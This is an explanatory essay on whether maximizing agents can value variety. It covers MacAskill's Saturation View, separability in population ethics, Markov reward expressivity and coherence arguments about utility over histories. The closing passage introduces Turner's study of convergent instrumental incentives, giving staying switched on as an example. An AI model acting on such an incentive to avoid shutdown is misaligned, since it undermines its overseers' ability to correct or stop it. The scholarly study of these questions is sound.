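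The philosopher John Broome restated the theorem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) in terms of what is good for people, and defended its premises. He handles some apparent exceptions to separability by counting them as part of people's welfare. For example, if unfairness harms the person who suffers it, a theory that adds up individual welfare can account for it. Economists have also looked for weaker premises. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) notes that earlier derivations rest on seemingly strong assumptions, and derives a family of additive views from a new combination of weaker ones.

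### Welfare can depend on other people

Broome's approach to unfairness can also work for variety, if people benefit from living among others who are different. Suppose each of the two people gains 0.3 when the other has a different pattern. In AA, each has a welfare of 0.5. In AB, the first has 0.8 and the second has 0.7, for a total of 1.5. BB still totals 0.8. These totals match the variety-valuing agent's utilities, so its utility function is now a sum over people, though still not over regions. Pareto now implies that AB is better than AA, because both people are better off.

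In a comment on MacAskill's replies to readers of the Forethought draft, one reader gives a more realistic example. Suppose relationships are part of what makes a life go well, and a relationship with your own clone is worth less than one with someone different. A planner maximizing total welfare would then have to create communities of different people. The commenter points out that this is compatible with separability, because a person's surroundings affect how much welfare they have but not how much a given level of welfare counts.

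MacAskill suggests that variety could be a *moral public good*, something that everyone wants but nobody provides alone. Suppose ten people all live the best kind of life, A, and each would gain 0.05 if at least one of them lived differently. Anyone who switched to a different life, B, would lose 0.1 and gain only 0.05, so nobody switches. If they drew lots to decide who switches, each would gain 0.05 for certain and have a one-in-ten chance of losing 0.1. That is an expected gain of 0.04 for everyone, so even Pareto for lotteries can favour a varied world.

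None of this answers MacAskill's original question, because he stipulates that the people in Homogeneity are at least as well off as those in Variety. If copying people would make them lonely, a world of copies who are that well off may be hard to create. But if we could create it, we would still have to decide whether the sameness was bad in itself.

### Why should ancient lives matter?

If value isn't separable, facts about people we can't affect may change what we ought to do. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces this objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981, and the usual example of the ancient Egyptians to Derek Parfit in 1984. Both were arguing against average utilitarianism, on which the better world is the one with higher average welfare.

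Suppose ten people are alive, each with a welfare of 4, and they could have a child with a welfare of 5 without affecting anyone else. If we count only the living, the child raises the average from 4 to 4.09. But if 90 ancient Egyptians each had a welfare of 6, the child lowers the average of everyone who has ever lived from 5.80 to 5.79. Parents who wanted to raise that average would need to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have the child, which seems absurd.

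An agent that values variety has a similar problem. If one region in the two-region world is ancient Egypt and the other is the present, the agent wants the present to have whichever of A and B the Egyptians did not have.

The economists Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, showed where the opposite principle leads. They considered histories that can differ in how many people live, when they are born, how long they live and how well their lives go. Their main axiom, *independence of the utilities of the dead*, says roughly that if some people have already died and their lives are the same in both options, how well those lives went doesn't affect which option is better. Blackorby and colleagues use this axiom to characterize views of the form

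*V* = Σ [*g*(*u*ᵢ) − *g*(*c*)],

where *u*ᵢ is a person's lifetime welfare, *g* is an increasing function and *c* is a *critical level*. Adding a person whose welfare is above *c* makes the world better, and adding one below *c* makes it worse. If *g* is a straight line and *c* is zero, this is total utilitarianism. A curved *g* can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Their analysis also rules out counting people's welfare for less merely because they live later.

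*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* describes full separability between individuals as the simplest way to avoid every objection of this kind. Separability leads to the same family of views if we also accept anonymity, completeness, Pareto and continuity.

Giving up only Anonymity would let a theory consider what kind of life a person has, but it would not make the theory favor variety. The theory could add up a term for each person that depends on both the kind of life and its welfare, perhaps counting a unit of joy for more than a unit of calm. But the value of each life would still not depend on how many copies of it existed, so the best use of any fixed amount of resources would be to repeat whichever kind gave the most value per unit of resources.

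Valuing variety therefore requires giving up separability. As MacAskill notes in the Forethought draft, a world is varied only if some lives differ from others, so a theory that values variety has to compare lives with each other. But giving up separability isn't enough, since average utilitarianism gives it up and still prefers Homogeneity.

### Can we just ignore the past?

A defender of a non-separable view could tell people to consider only the future they can affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example in which two average utilitarians who follow this advice end up with a result neither wants.

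Ann chooses first. She can create one person with a welfare of 0, who will be dead before Ben chooses, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live later. Ben can then create three people with a welfare of 5 or one person with a welfare of 6. If Ann creates the earlier person, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, because 6 is a higher average than 5. From Ann's point of view, the average is then 3. If she creates the later person, Ben has to include the −1 in his average. He then creates the three people at 5, because the average is 3.5 with them and 2.5 with the one person at 6.

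Ann therefore creates the person at −1. But both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which averages 3.75 from Ann's point of view and 5 from Ben's. They have the same values and all the relevant information, and still do worse than they could have. Tarsney and Thomas add that ignoring part of the world means giving up the idea that we should make the world as a whole better.

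### Who benefits from variety?

In 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection to the Saturation View, that turning Homogeneity into Variety requires making at least one person worse off and benefits no one. A critic who agrees with Thornley imagines two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one has the meal and the other has an equally enjoyable foot massage. Each person is equally well off in both worlds, so the critic asks what could make the second one better.

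In his replies to readers of the Forethought draft, MacAskill says his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what benefits each person. He adds that strict Pareto also rules out valuing nature, art or knowledge for its own sake. This reply shows that Thornley's objection rests on a general principle about value. It doesn't help persuade anyone who accepts that principle and is willing to deny that nature and art have value for their own sake.

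MacAskill's second reply is about variety within a life. Suppose you choose a long life of many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the single best one. Some moments will be worse than they could have been, but most people would think that objecting to this misses what makes the life as a whole good. MacAskill argues that if the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, then the same reasoning applies to a world of many people.

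MacAskill describes two ways to develop the idea that the boundaries between people don't matter. The *disuniting* approach, a term he takes from Broome, treats each moment of experience as separate, even from other moments in the same life, and most naturally leads to adding up the moments' values. MacAskill's alternative, the *uniting* approach, treats all lives as if they belonged to one person, so what happens in one life can affect the value of another. The idea alone doesn't determine which approach to take.

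The same choice arises between two ways of imagining an impartial observer. Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each person in a world. For this observer, the lives in a world are like prizes in a lottery, since only one of them will be the observer's own. AA is worth 0.5 and AB is worth 0.45, so the observer prefers AA. In another version, which the Forethought draft credits to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, the observer would live through all the lives in a world. The lives are then parts of one long life, and can complement each other as left and right shoes do. Variety between lives can't matter in itself in the first version, but it can in the second if variety within a single life does.

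Some readers don't accept even the claim about a single life. In comments on the Forethought summary, one commenter argues that people who prefer Variety are counting the same thing twice. We expect to be bored or to miss something in a uniform world, but the welfare levels in the example already include any such loss. MacAskill stipulates that the repeated experience never becomes boring, but the commenter replies that nobody can really imagine this, because nothing in human life is like it. This objection is a good reason to trust intuitions about Homogeneity less. It gives no reason to think variety is worthless, though, and someone may still prefer a varied life after thinking carefully about the stipulation.

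### How often would distant lives matter?

MacAskill accepts that the Saturation View isn't separable, but argues in the Forethought draft that distant lives would rarely affect our choices. One reason is that a life affects the value of another only if both add intensity to some of the same types. If two populations have no such overlap, their combined value is the sum of their separate values.

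The nine-type grid is too small to show this, because every type in it reaches the middle cell. Suppose instead that there are many unrelated types, that each reaches only itself, and that the saturation function is still *x*/(*x* + 1). We can create either 1.2 units of welfare of type A or 1 unit of type B. If neither type exists yet, A adds 0.545 and B adds 0.5, so we should choose A. If the ancient Egyptians had 3 units of type A, another 1.2 units would add only 0.058, so we should choose B. But if the Egyptians had only type C welfare, it would not affect our choice.

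MacAskill thinks the past may be relevant when there is a lot of overlap. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he would find it natural to take that into account and create something new. He also tentatively suggests a link to Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit thought psychological continuity, such as shared memories and character, is what matters in survival. If a distant life is similar enough to yours, it might be partly a continuation of your own, even with no causal connection between them. Fewer people expect separability to hold within a life, so its failure between such similar lives might be less surprising.

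MacAskill's other reason is that saturation may set in late. With a function such as *x*/(1 + *x*¹⁰)<sup>1/10</sup>, the past makes almost no difference and the Saturation View nearly matches total utilitarianism until there are very many similar experiences.

But with the same function, if past lives have brought a type's intensity to 3, another 0.1 units adds only about half a millionth. With the simpler function *x*/(*x* + 1), it would add about 0.006. Delaying saturation this way protects separability in small worlds but makes dependence on other lives more extreme in large ones.

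A commenter on the Forethought summary objects that, on this view, a deep and happy life would add almost nothing to the world's value if there were enough similar lives elsewhere, and that we may never find out whether such lives exist on distant planets. Defenders can't dismiss the case just because it involves huge numbers, since they reject total utilitarianism partly because of what it implies about huge populations. MacAskill says in the Forethought draft that an infinite universe might already contain every type to its limit. We could then improve the world only by the infinitesimal amounts that his preferred version allows.

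### Adding lives to a very large world

Some non-additive theories start to behave like additive ones when most of the population is beyond our influence. Average utilitarianism is the simplest example that Tarsney and Thomas discuss. Suppose a background population of size *Z* has an average welfare of *c*, and we add a group of *n* people with a total welfare of *T*. The average changes by

(*T* − *cn*) / (*n* + *Z*).

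If *Z* is much larger than any group we could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The best option is then the one with the highest *T* − *cn*, as in critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of *c*.

Even a small background population can change which option an average utilitarian prefers. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create another 100 people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first option gives an average of 2 and the second 1.45. With five more people in the background at a welfare of 0, the averages become 1.33 and 1.39, so an average utilitarian now agrees with a total utilitarian that we should create the 100 people.

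Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories, as long as the background keeps the same average or distribution of welfare as it grows.

| Theory | How it values a world | What it approaches against a large background |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Average welfare | Critical-level utilitarianism |
| Variable value views | Average welfare, multiplied by a function of population size that levels off | Critical-level utilitarianism |
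| Many egalitarian views | Total or average welfare, minus a penalty for inequality | A sum that gives extra weight to the badly off |
| Bounded rank discounting | A sum in which better-off people have less weight, but never less than some positive amount | Total utilitarianism, if nobody we add is worse off than everyone in the background |
| Geometric rank discounting | A similar sum in which the weights shrink towards zero | Absolute priority for the worse off |

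The last theory is an exception, since no ordinary sum of welfare gives absolute priority to the worse off. Suppose the background contains many people with a welfare of 100. Geometric rank discounting favors adding two people at 99 over adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because so many people rank below the person at 1,000 that this person gets almost no weight.

Real background populations may be large enough for these results to matter. Tarsney and Thomas assume conservatively that there have been 100 billion wild mammals alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year. Over 66 million years, that makes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people alive today. If the past counts, an average utilitarian should often act like someone who adds up welfare above a critical level.

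### What would a variety-lover add to a large world?

These theorems don't cover theories that value variety of kinds. Tarsney and Thomas describe a population only by the number of individuals at each level of welfare, so their model can't distinguish Variety\* from Homogeneity. We have to work out separately what the Saturation View would recommend in a large world.

Suppose again that types A and B are unrelated and the saturation function is *x*/(*x* + 1). An agent can create 10 units of welfare, divided between the two types as it likes. In an empty world, 10 units of one type are worth 0.91, while 5 units of each are worth 1.67 together, so the agent wants a mixture. Now suppose the world already contains 1,000 units of A and 100 units of B. Adding 10 units of B increases the world's value by 0.00089, compared with 0.00047 for 5 units of each and about 0.00001 for 10 units of A, so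 the agent makes only B.

This happens because 10 units are few compared with the 100 that exist, so the tenth unit of B adds almost as much as the first. As the background grows in the same proportions, the value of what the agent adds approaches a sum in which rarer types have more weight. An agent that values variety across the whole world can then make its own small part uniform, and someone who saw only that part might conclude that the agent didn't care about variety.

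The result depends on what already exists and on the saturation function. If the world contained no C or D, the agent would do best to make 5 units of each. With the function 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, the sum never becomes a good approximation, because existing lives reduce the value of every further unit of the same type by the same proportion.

Agents like this can also be manipulated. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans create vast numbers of small animals with welfare close to zero and send us the evidence. Our background average is now close to zero, so we start maximizing total welfare, as the Andromedans wanted. Similarly, someone who wanted the variety-valuing agent to make more A could fill a distant region with B. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a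 weighty reason to reject non-additive theories, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

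## Can a maximizer value variety over time?

The two regions of the small world can also stand for two days, so AB is a day of A followed by a day of B. The additive agent gets 0.5 for a day of A and 0.4 for a day of B, so it makes AA. The variety-valuing agent assigns utilities to whole histories (1 for AA, 1.5 for AB and BA, 0.8 for BB), so it spends one day on each pattern.

But agents usually choose one day at a time, and in many models of sequential choice the payoff at each step depends only on the agent's present situation. Whether an agent in such a model can want B today because it had A yesterday depends on what counts as part of its present situation.

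### Rewards that depend on yesterday

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, an agent receives a number called a *reward* at each step and learns to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. The standard models describe the agent's situation at each step as a *state*. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

If the state records only the date, no Markov reward gives the variety-valuing agent's totals, even if the rewards differ between the two days. The reason is the same as for sums over regions. Now suppose the state also records the previous day's pattern. The reward on day one is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and the rewards on day two are as follows.

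| Pattern on day two | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The variety-valuing agent's utilities can be written as sums of daily rewards: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for AA, 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 for AB, 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5 for BA, and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for BB. Each day's reward is the additive agent's 0.5 for A or 0.4 for B, plus 0.6 on day two if the pattern has changed. So a utility function that is "additive over states" rules out a taste for variety only if the states leave out the facts about the past that the taste depends on.

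*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a general recipe for such rewards. The reward for a step is the utility of the history with that step included, minus the utility of the history before it. For example, B after A earns *u*(AB) − *u*(A) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. When we add up the rewards for a whole history, the utilities of the unfinished histories cancel, leaving only the utility of the complete history. The recipe works for any utility function over histories, which is one reason critics argue that defining utility over histories makes coherence trivial. A practical drawback is that the agent may have to remember everything that has happened to it.

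We could also divide the same utilities between the days differently, for example by assigning no reward to day one and the history's whole utility to day two. The agent would rank the four histories exactly as before. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language and the preferences they express to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two quite different sets of rewards can express the same preferences.

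### The axiom behind memoryless rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what this hypothesis assumes. They consider an agent with preferences between lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the agent has a utility function over histories, but its rewards may depend on the entire past. For the reward to be Markov, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*.

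The axiom applies when the same step *t* is added before any two histories *g* and *h*. The difference in utility between the longer histories must then be γ(*t*) times the difference between *g* and *h*, where γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on *t*. Bowling and colleagues state this as an indifference between two lotteries, so it doesn't presuppose utilities. If γ(*t*) is 1, for example, the agent is indifferent between a coin toss that gives "*t* then *g*" or *h* and one that gives "*t* then *h*" or *g*. Both tosses give *t* with the same probability, and the agent doesn't care which history it comes before.

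It takes only a line to derive the reward. Let *g* be the empty history, with a utility of zero. The axiom then says that *u*(*t* then *h*) − *u*(*t*) = γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*). If we call *u*(*t*) the reward for *t* and write it as *r*(*t*), we get

*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

Applying this formula at every step turns the utility of a history into a sum of rewards, with γ discounting later rewards. The converse also holds, so the five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a utility function of this form.

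The variety-valuing agent violates the fifth axiom. By itself, a day of A is worth 0.1 more than a day of B, but after a day of A, another A is worth 0.5 less than B, so γ(A) would have to be −5. Choosing other utilities for single days wouldn't fix this. Bowling and colleagues prove that, if γ can be any non-negative number, their axiom is equivalent (given the other four) to the simpler *Memoryless* axiom, under which adding the same step before two histories never changes which is better. An agent that prefers B after A and A after B can't satisfy this, whichever it prefers on its own.

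Some agents that satisfy all five axioms have a mixed best history. Suppose an agent chooses A or B on each of two days. A earns 0.5 and B earns 0.4, but A halves the value of everything after it (γ(A) = 0.5), while B leaves later value unchanged (γ(B) = 1). AA is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, AB is worth 0.7, BB is worth 0.8, and BA is worth 0.9, so the agent does best to save A for the second day. It doesn't value variety for its own sake, though, since AB ranks lowest and the agent prefers A on the second day whatever it did on the first.

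### Tasks that no such reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the same limit from a reward designer's perspective. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and must convey it through a Markov reward. One way to specify a task is to list the acceptable *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy does worse.

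Some tasks have no such reward. In one example, Bob can take action A or B in each of two states, and Alice wants him to take a different action in each. She doesn't mind which action goes where. If Bob passes through each state once, the acceptable results are AB and BA. As with a sum over regions, AB and BA can't both earn more than AA and BB. Alice has the variety-valuing agent's preference in another setting, and Bowling and colleagues confirm that her task violates their fifth axiom.

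A preference for sameness causes the same problem. If Alice instead wanted Bob to repeat whatever he did first, AA and BB would both have to earn more than AB and BA, which is also impossible. Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

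They also give a different kind of example, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what it does in a state Bob never reaches. Both policies lead to the same history, so no reward can favor one over the other. Bowling and colleagues reasonably exclude such cases at the outset, because a preference between outcomes requires outcomes that differ.

These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that expressed them. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another, although this trend may be specific to the environments tested. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a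 suitable reward for a given task or reports that none exists.

Giving the agent several rewards at once avoids the problem, but it can violate the independence axiom. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can characterize it. For Alice's task, we could give one point of one kind for each A and one point of another kind for each B, and accept a policy if it earns at least one point of each kind. AB and BA pass this test, while AA and BB fail. But if we apply the test to expected points, a coin toss between AA and BB also passes, because it gives one point of each kind on average. The agent then strictly prefers the coin toss to either of its possible results, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the general point that gaining expressive power from several rewards means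 giving up at least one of the axioms. If we instead apply the test to the points actually earned by the end, the agent is coherent again, but it has to remember whether it has already made A.

### How much does the agent need to remember?

The table of rewards for day two works only if something records yesterday's pattern. A standard device for this in computer science is a *reward machine*, a small memory with finitely many settings that changes as events occur and determines the reward. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a reward that is not Markov relative to the environment's states can still be Markov relative to those states combined with the memory's setting. The variety-valuing agent needs three settings, for "nothing yet", "A yesterday" and "B yesterday".

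Other tastes for variety require more memory. Suppose an agent can make any of ten patterns and gets a bonus each time it makes one for the first time. It must remember which patterns it has already made, so its memory needs 1,024 settings, one for each possible set of used patterns. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* remarks that interest in something repeated recovers over time, so strawberries every six months may stay almost as good as ever. An agent with that taste must remember how long ago it last ate strawberries, up to about six months.

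A reward machine can't represent tastes that require counting without limit. For example, an agent might earn a point every evening on which A and B have filled equally many days so far. The longer it lived, the more memory it would need. If its lifespan were fixed at 100 days, finitely many settings would be enough, because the difference between the two counts could never exceed 100. Abel and Ho describe related work from 2025 by Ávila Pires and colleagues, in which the agent's state includes a running total, so the agent can have goals such as keeping that total within a certain range. Such an agent could aim for 40 to 60 days of A out of 100.

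In these examples, we chose the memory to suit the taste. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient memory from the preferences themselves, for an agent whose decisions end after a fixed number of periods. Roughly, two pasts can share a setting if they leave the world in the same physical condition, if each plan for the future is as good after one as after the other, and if this remains true whenever the same thing happens next in both. For example, an agent might get the bonus of 0.6 every time today's pattern differs from yesterday's. After twenty days there are over a million possible pasts, but if we count only the rewards still to come, they fall into two groups, those that ended with A and those that ended with B.

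### Koopmans's stationarity

Economists studied a similar condition long before reinforcement learning existed. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) asked why people prefer good things sooner. He showed that a few simple postulates about endless histories of consumption imply this impatience, at least for broad classes of histories. One of these postulates is *stationarity*. If two histories begin with the same day, removing that day and moving everything else one day earlier doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

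Stationarity is the Memoryless axiom for endless histories without chance. Suppose an agent prefers "A, B, then C forever" to "A, A, then C forever" because it likes a change on the second day. Both histories start with A, so by stationarity it must also prefer "B, then C forever" to "A, then C forever". But if it also prefers "B, A, then C forever" to "B, B, then C forever", stationarity implies that it prefers "A, then C forever" to "B, then C forever", which is a contradiction. So a stationary agent can't want both B after A and A after B.

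Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a simplified version of Koopmans's result. They add a second condition, that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what happens later. Together with some technical conditions, the two are equivalent to *discounted utility*, on which the value of a history is

*u*(*x*₁) + ρ*u*(*x*₂) + ρ²*u*(*x*₃) + …,

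where *x*₁ is the first day's consumption, *x*₂ the second day's, and so on, and the discount factor ρ is between 0 and 1. If the agent can have anything it likes on every day, it should choose whatever has the highest *u* every time.

Stationarity leads to a uniform best history even without the condition on trade-offs. Suppose there is a best history, and it begins with A.

1. The whole history is at least as good as the part that follows its first day, because no history is better.
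2. By stationarity, "A, then the whole history" is at least as good as "A, then the part that follows". The second of these is just the best history itself, so "A, then the whole history" is also a best history.
3. Repeating the step puts as many days of A in front as we like. If changes far enough in the future make as little difference as we like, then A forever is also a best history.

The proof works only for histories that never end, because removing a day from a two-day history leaves a choice about a single day, which is a different kind of choice. That is why the agent that saved A for last could have a mixed best history.

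There is little reason to think that a rational agent must be stationary. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want wine today. They know they will have wine in nine days, so they don't want it in ten. This violates stationarity, but nobody would call it irrational. The post adds that Koopmans himself acknowledged that the condition has no normative plausibility.

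Stationarity does not follow from consistency over time, although some economists have argued that it does. The post traces one version of their argument to Yoram Halevy in 2015. Suppose you prefer wine to no wine today. If your tastes don't change, you will still prefer wine "today" when day ten arrives, so if you agree with your future self, you must already prefer wine on day ten. This wrongly assumes that unchanging tastes lead to the same preference on both days. "Wine today" means wine after a day without it in one case and wine after a day with it in the other, so the same tastes can favor different choices. Once we compare whole histories, including the past, the drinker agrees with their future self about day ten and has no reason to have stationary preferences. Koopmans's histories leave out the past because they begin with the present.

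### Keeping to a plan

The variety-valuing agent sticks to its plan. On the first morning, it plans to make A that day and B the next. On the second morning, having made A, it can still choose between the histories AA and AB. It assigns them the same utilities as before, 1 and 1.5, because the first day is still part of the outcome, so it makes B as planned.

The same is true when chance is involved, as long as the agent has a fixed utility function over histories and maximizes its expected value. The expected utility of a plan is a sum with one term for each event that might happen first. Each term is the event's probability times the expected utility of the histories that continue from it. Changing what the agent will do after one event affects only that event's term. So if the agent could do better by abandoning the best plan after some event, a plan that included that change from the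 start would have had higher expected utility, and the original plan would not have been the best.

Bowling and colleagues call the underlying principle *Sequential Consistency*, which says that whether one continuation of a history is better than another doesn't depend on whether that history has already happened or is only possible. They note that it follows from independence and seems much harder to reject than independence. Haskell assumes a related principle for agents whose tastes depend on their past. If an agent will prefer one continuation to another whatever happens next, given its full history up to that point, it should now prefer a plan with the preferred continuation.

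An agent that violates independence can abandon its plan even if it remembers its past perfectly. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 for itself, and dislikes variance in its total. Suppose it values a plan at the mean total minus three times the variance. Choosing the opposite of what it received guarantees a total of 1, so that plan is worth 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, so that plan is worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent therefore plans to choose the opposite. But if it receives 1, choosing 1 again guarantees a total of 2, which it prefers to the total of 1 it had planned. It changes its mind because the plan was meant to reduce the spread between two possible totals, and one of them is no longer possible.

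Plans can also fail because the agent measures time from the present. Many people would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but when the hundredth day comes, they take the $100. An agent with a fixed utility function over histories keeps the same preference between "$100 on day 100" and "$110 on day 101" as the date approaches.

Forgetting has a similar effect. If the variety-valuing agent makes A on the first day and then forgets it, it may treat the second day as a separate history. A single day of A is worth 0.5 and a single day of B is worth 0.4, so it makes A again and ends up with AA. Fishburn's diner most wants steak tonight and chicken tomorrow. If the diner forgets every dinner overnight and makes a new two-day plan each evening, the diner eats steak every night, always intending to have chicken the next day. An observer might never guess that this uniformity came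 from a preference for variety.

An agent without a memory can still vary its patterns if it knows the date, by following the rule "A on the first day, B on the second". But suppose a coin toss decides the first day's pattern. An agent that remembers the result can always make the other pattern on the second day, for a utility of 1.5. An agent that has forgotten the result does best by making A, which gives AA or BA with equal probability and an expected utility of 1.25. A note recording the first day's pattern would raise this agent's expected utility by 0.25.

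## Does utility over histories make coherence an empty requirement?

An agent that prefers AB to AA over two days is coherent if its outcomes are whole histories. But any behaviour at all may maximize the expected value of some utility function over histories. If so, coherence is a weak defence of the agent's preference for variety, and we can't infer much from it about what a paperclip maximizer will do.

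### A utility function for every policy

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) shows how to construct a utility function that any given policy maximizes. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it takes the action that its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy therefore earns the maximum utility at every step.

Suppose a policy makes A on the first day and then repeats whatever was made on the first day. Each history gets one point of utility for every step that follows the policy, so AA gets 2, AB and BB get 1, and BA gets 0. BB gets a point because its second step repeats its first, as the policy requires. If the policy instead makes A and then switches, the same construction gives 2 to AB and 1 to AA. The construction can therefore give the highest utility to either a uniform or a varied history.

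A utility function over histories can also describe a robot that constantly twitches, or an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Shah thinks nobody could exploit these agents, although it is hard to see them as having preferences in the ordinary sense.

The construction needs a small fix if the agent's actions affect how long the game lasts. Suppose the policy's first action ends the game, while any other first action allows nine more steps. Following the policy earns 1, but breaking it once and following it from then on earns 9. In a comment under Shah's post, a co-author of an earlier paper that used the construction suggested fixing this by giving the agent nothing after its first departure from the policy. Breaking the policy at the start then earns 0.

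Coherence is an empty requirement when we see only what an agent did and can choose the outcomes and their utilities afterwards. In Shah's construction, each policy leads to one definite history, so lotteries play no part and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require only a transitive ranking of histories. We can always supply one by putting the history that actually happened at the top. Shah doesn't conclude from this that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no content. If we fix the outcomes beforehand and ask about every lottery over them, the axioms exclude some preferences, such as strictly preferring a coin toss to both of its results.

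### Maurice's holidays

Philosophers discussed this problem long before Shah. In the standard example, from Broome's *Weighing Goods*, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks turning down the mountains would be cowardly.

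These preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice can reply that there are two ways to stay at home, one after turning down Rome and one after turning down the mountains, and only the second is cowardly. His ranking is then transitive. From best to worst, it is home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice.

The philosopher James Dreier, in *Rational Preference* (1996), saw that anyone can make this reply. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X on three occasions. The Y on the first occasion differs from the Y on the second because it is offered at a different time and with a different alternative. So no series of choices can prove that a person's preferences are intransitive. Dreier proposes asking the person whether those differences mattered to them. If they didn't, the choices were inconsistent.

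Broome proposes that we count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies a preference between them, whatever the person says. Staying at home counts as two different outcomes for Maurice if turning down the mountains really is cowardly. Otherwise it is one outcome, and his preferences are circular.

This rule gives the axioms some force, but to apply it we have to judge which differences are worth caring about, and we can't derive that judgment from the axioms. In *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this point against people who think rationality requires consistency but lets us want anything. He argues that consistency hardly limits what we choose unless some differences can't justify a preference.

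### Does variety justify a preference?

Whether the agent that values variety passes Broome's test depends partly on what we count as its outcomes. Suppose they are single dinners. Fishburn's diner wants chicken after steak and steak after chicken, so the diner's preference between the two dishes reverses from day to day. To make this consistent, we have to treat chicken after steak and chicken after chicken as different outcomes. Broome's rule allows this only if yesterday's dinner can justify a preference today. It surely can, since having eaten steak yesterday is an ordinary reason to want chicken today.

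Now suppose the outcomes are whole worlds. AA and AB differ in what the second region holds, and an agent can reasonably prefer A to B there, as the additive agent does. They are therefore different outcomes even if variety can't justify a preference, and the axioms don't determine which is better. A critic could still say that the variety-valuing agent prefers AB for a bad reason, but that criticizes its values.

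The rule matters when the patterns are equally good. Suppose A and B are two shades of blue, with no reason to prefer either. Then the only important difference between AA and AB is that one is uniform and the other mixed. If that can't justify a preference, all four worlds count as one outcome, and a rational agent must be indifferent between them. This would rule out a taste for sameness as well as a taste for variety, so it wouldn't help show that maximizers prefer uniform worlds.

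### Caring only about the final state

One could also give coherence more content by limiting what a utility function can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers a deterministic world and an agent that cares only about its state at some final time. Some policies are then optimal only if the utility function gives every final state the same value.

The simplest such policy always stays where it is, in a world where the agent can move from any state to any other at every step. If the agent stays in S when it could go anywhere, S must be at least as good as every other state. The policy also stays in every other state when it starts there, so all states must be equally good. With utility over histories, Shah's construction would make the same policy uniquely best.

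Shah grants that the theorem is more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right, though Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions behind his analysis.

Even an AI that cared only about the final state could value variety, because that state can have A in one place and B in another. An agent that always steers towards such a state is optimal for any utility function that ranks that state first, so johnswentworth's theorem doesn't exclude such an agent. But an AI that cares only about the final state can't care about the order in which things happened, unless the final state contains some record of it.

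### Which preferences make an agent keep its options open?

Alexander Turner used the same distinction in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021). A *convergent instrumental incentive* is a reason to do something that is useful for many different goals, such as staying switched on. Turner asked how common these incentives are among coherent agents.

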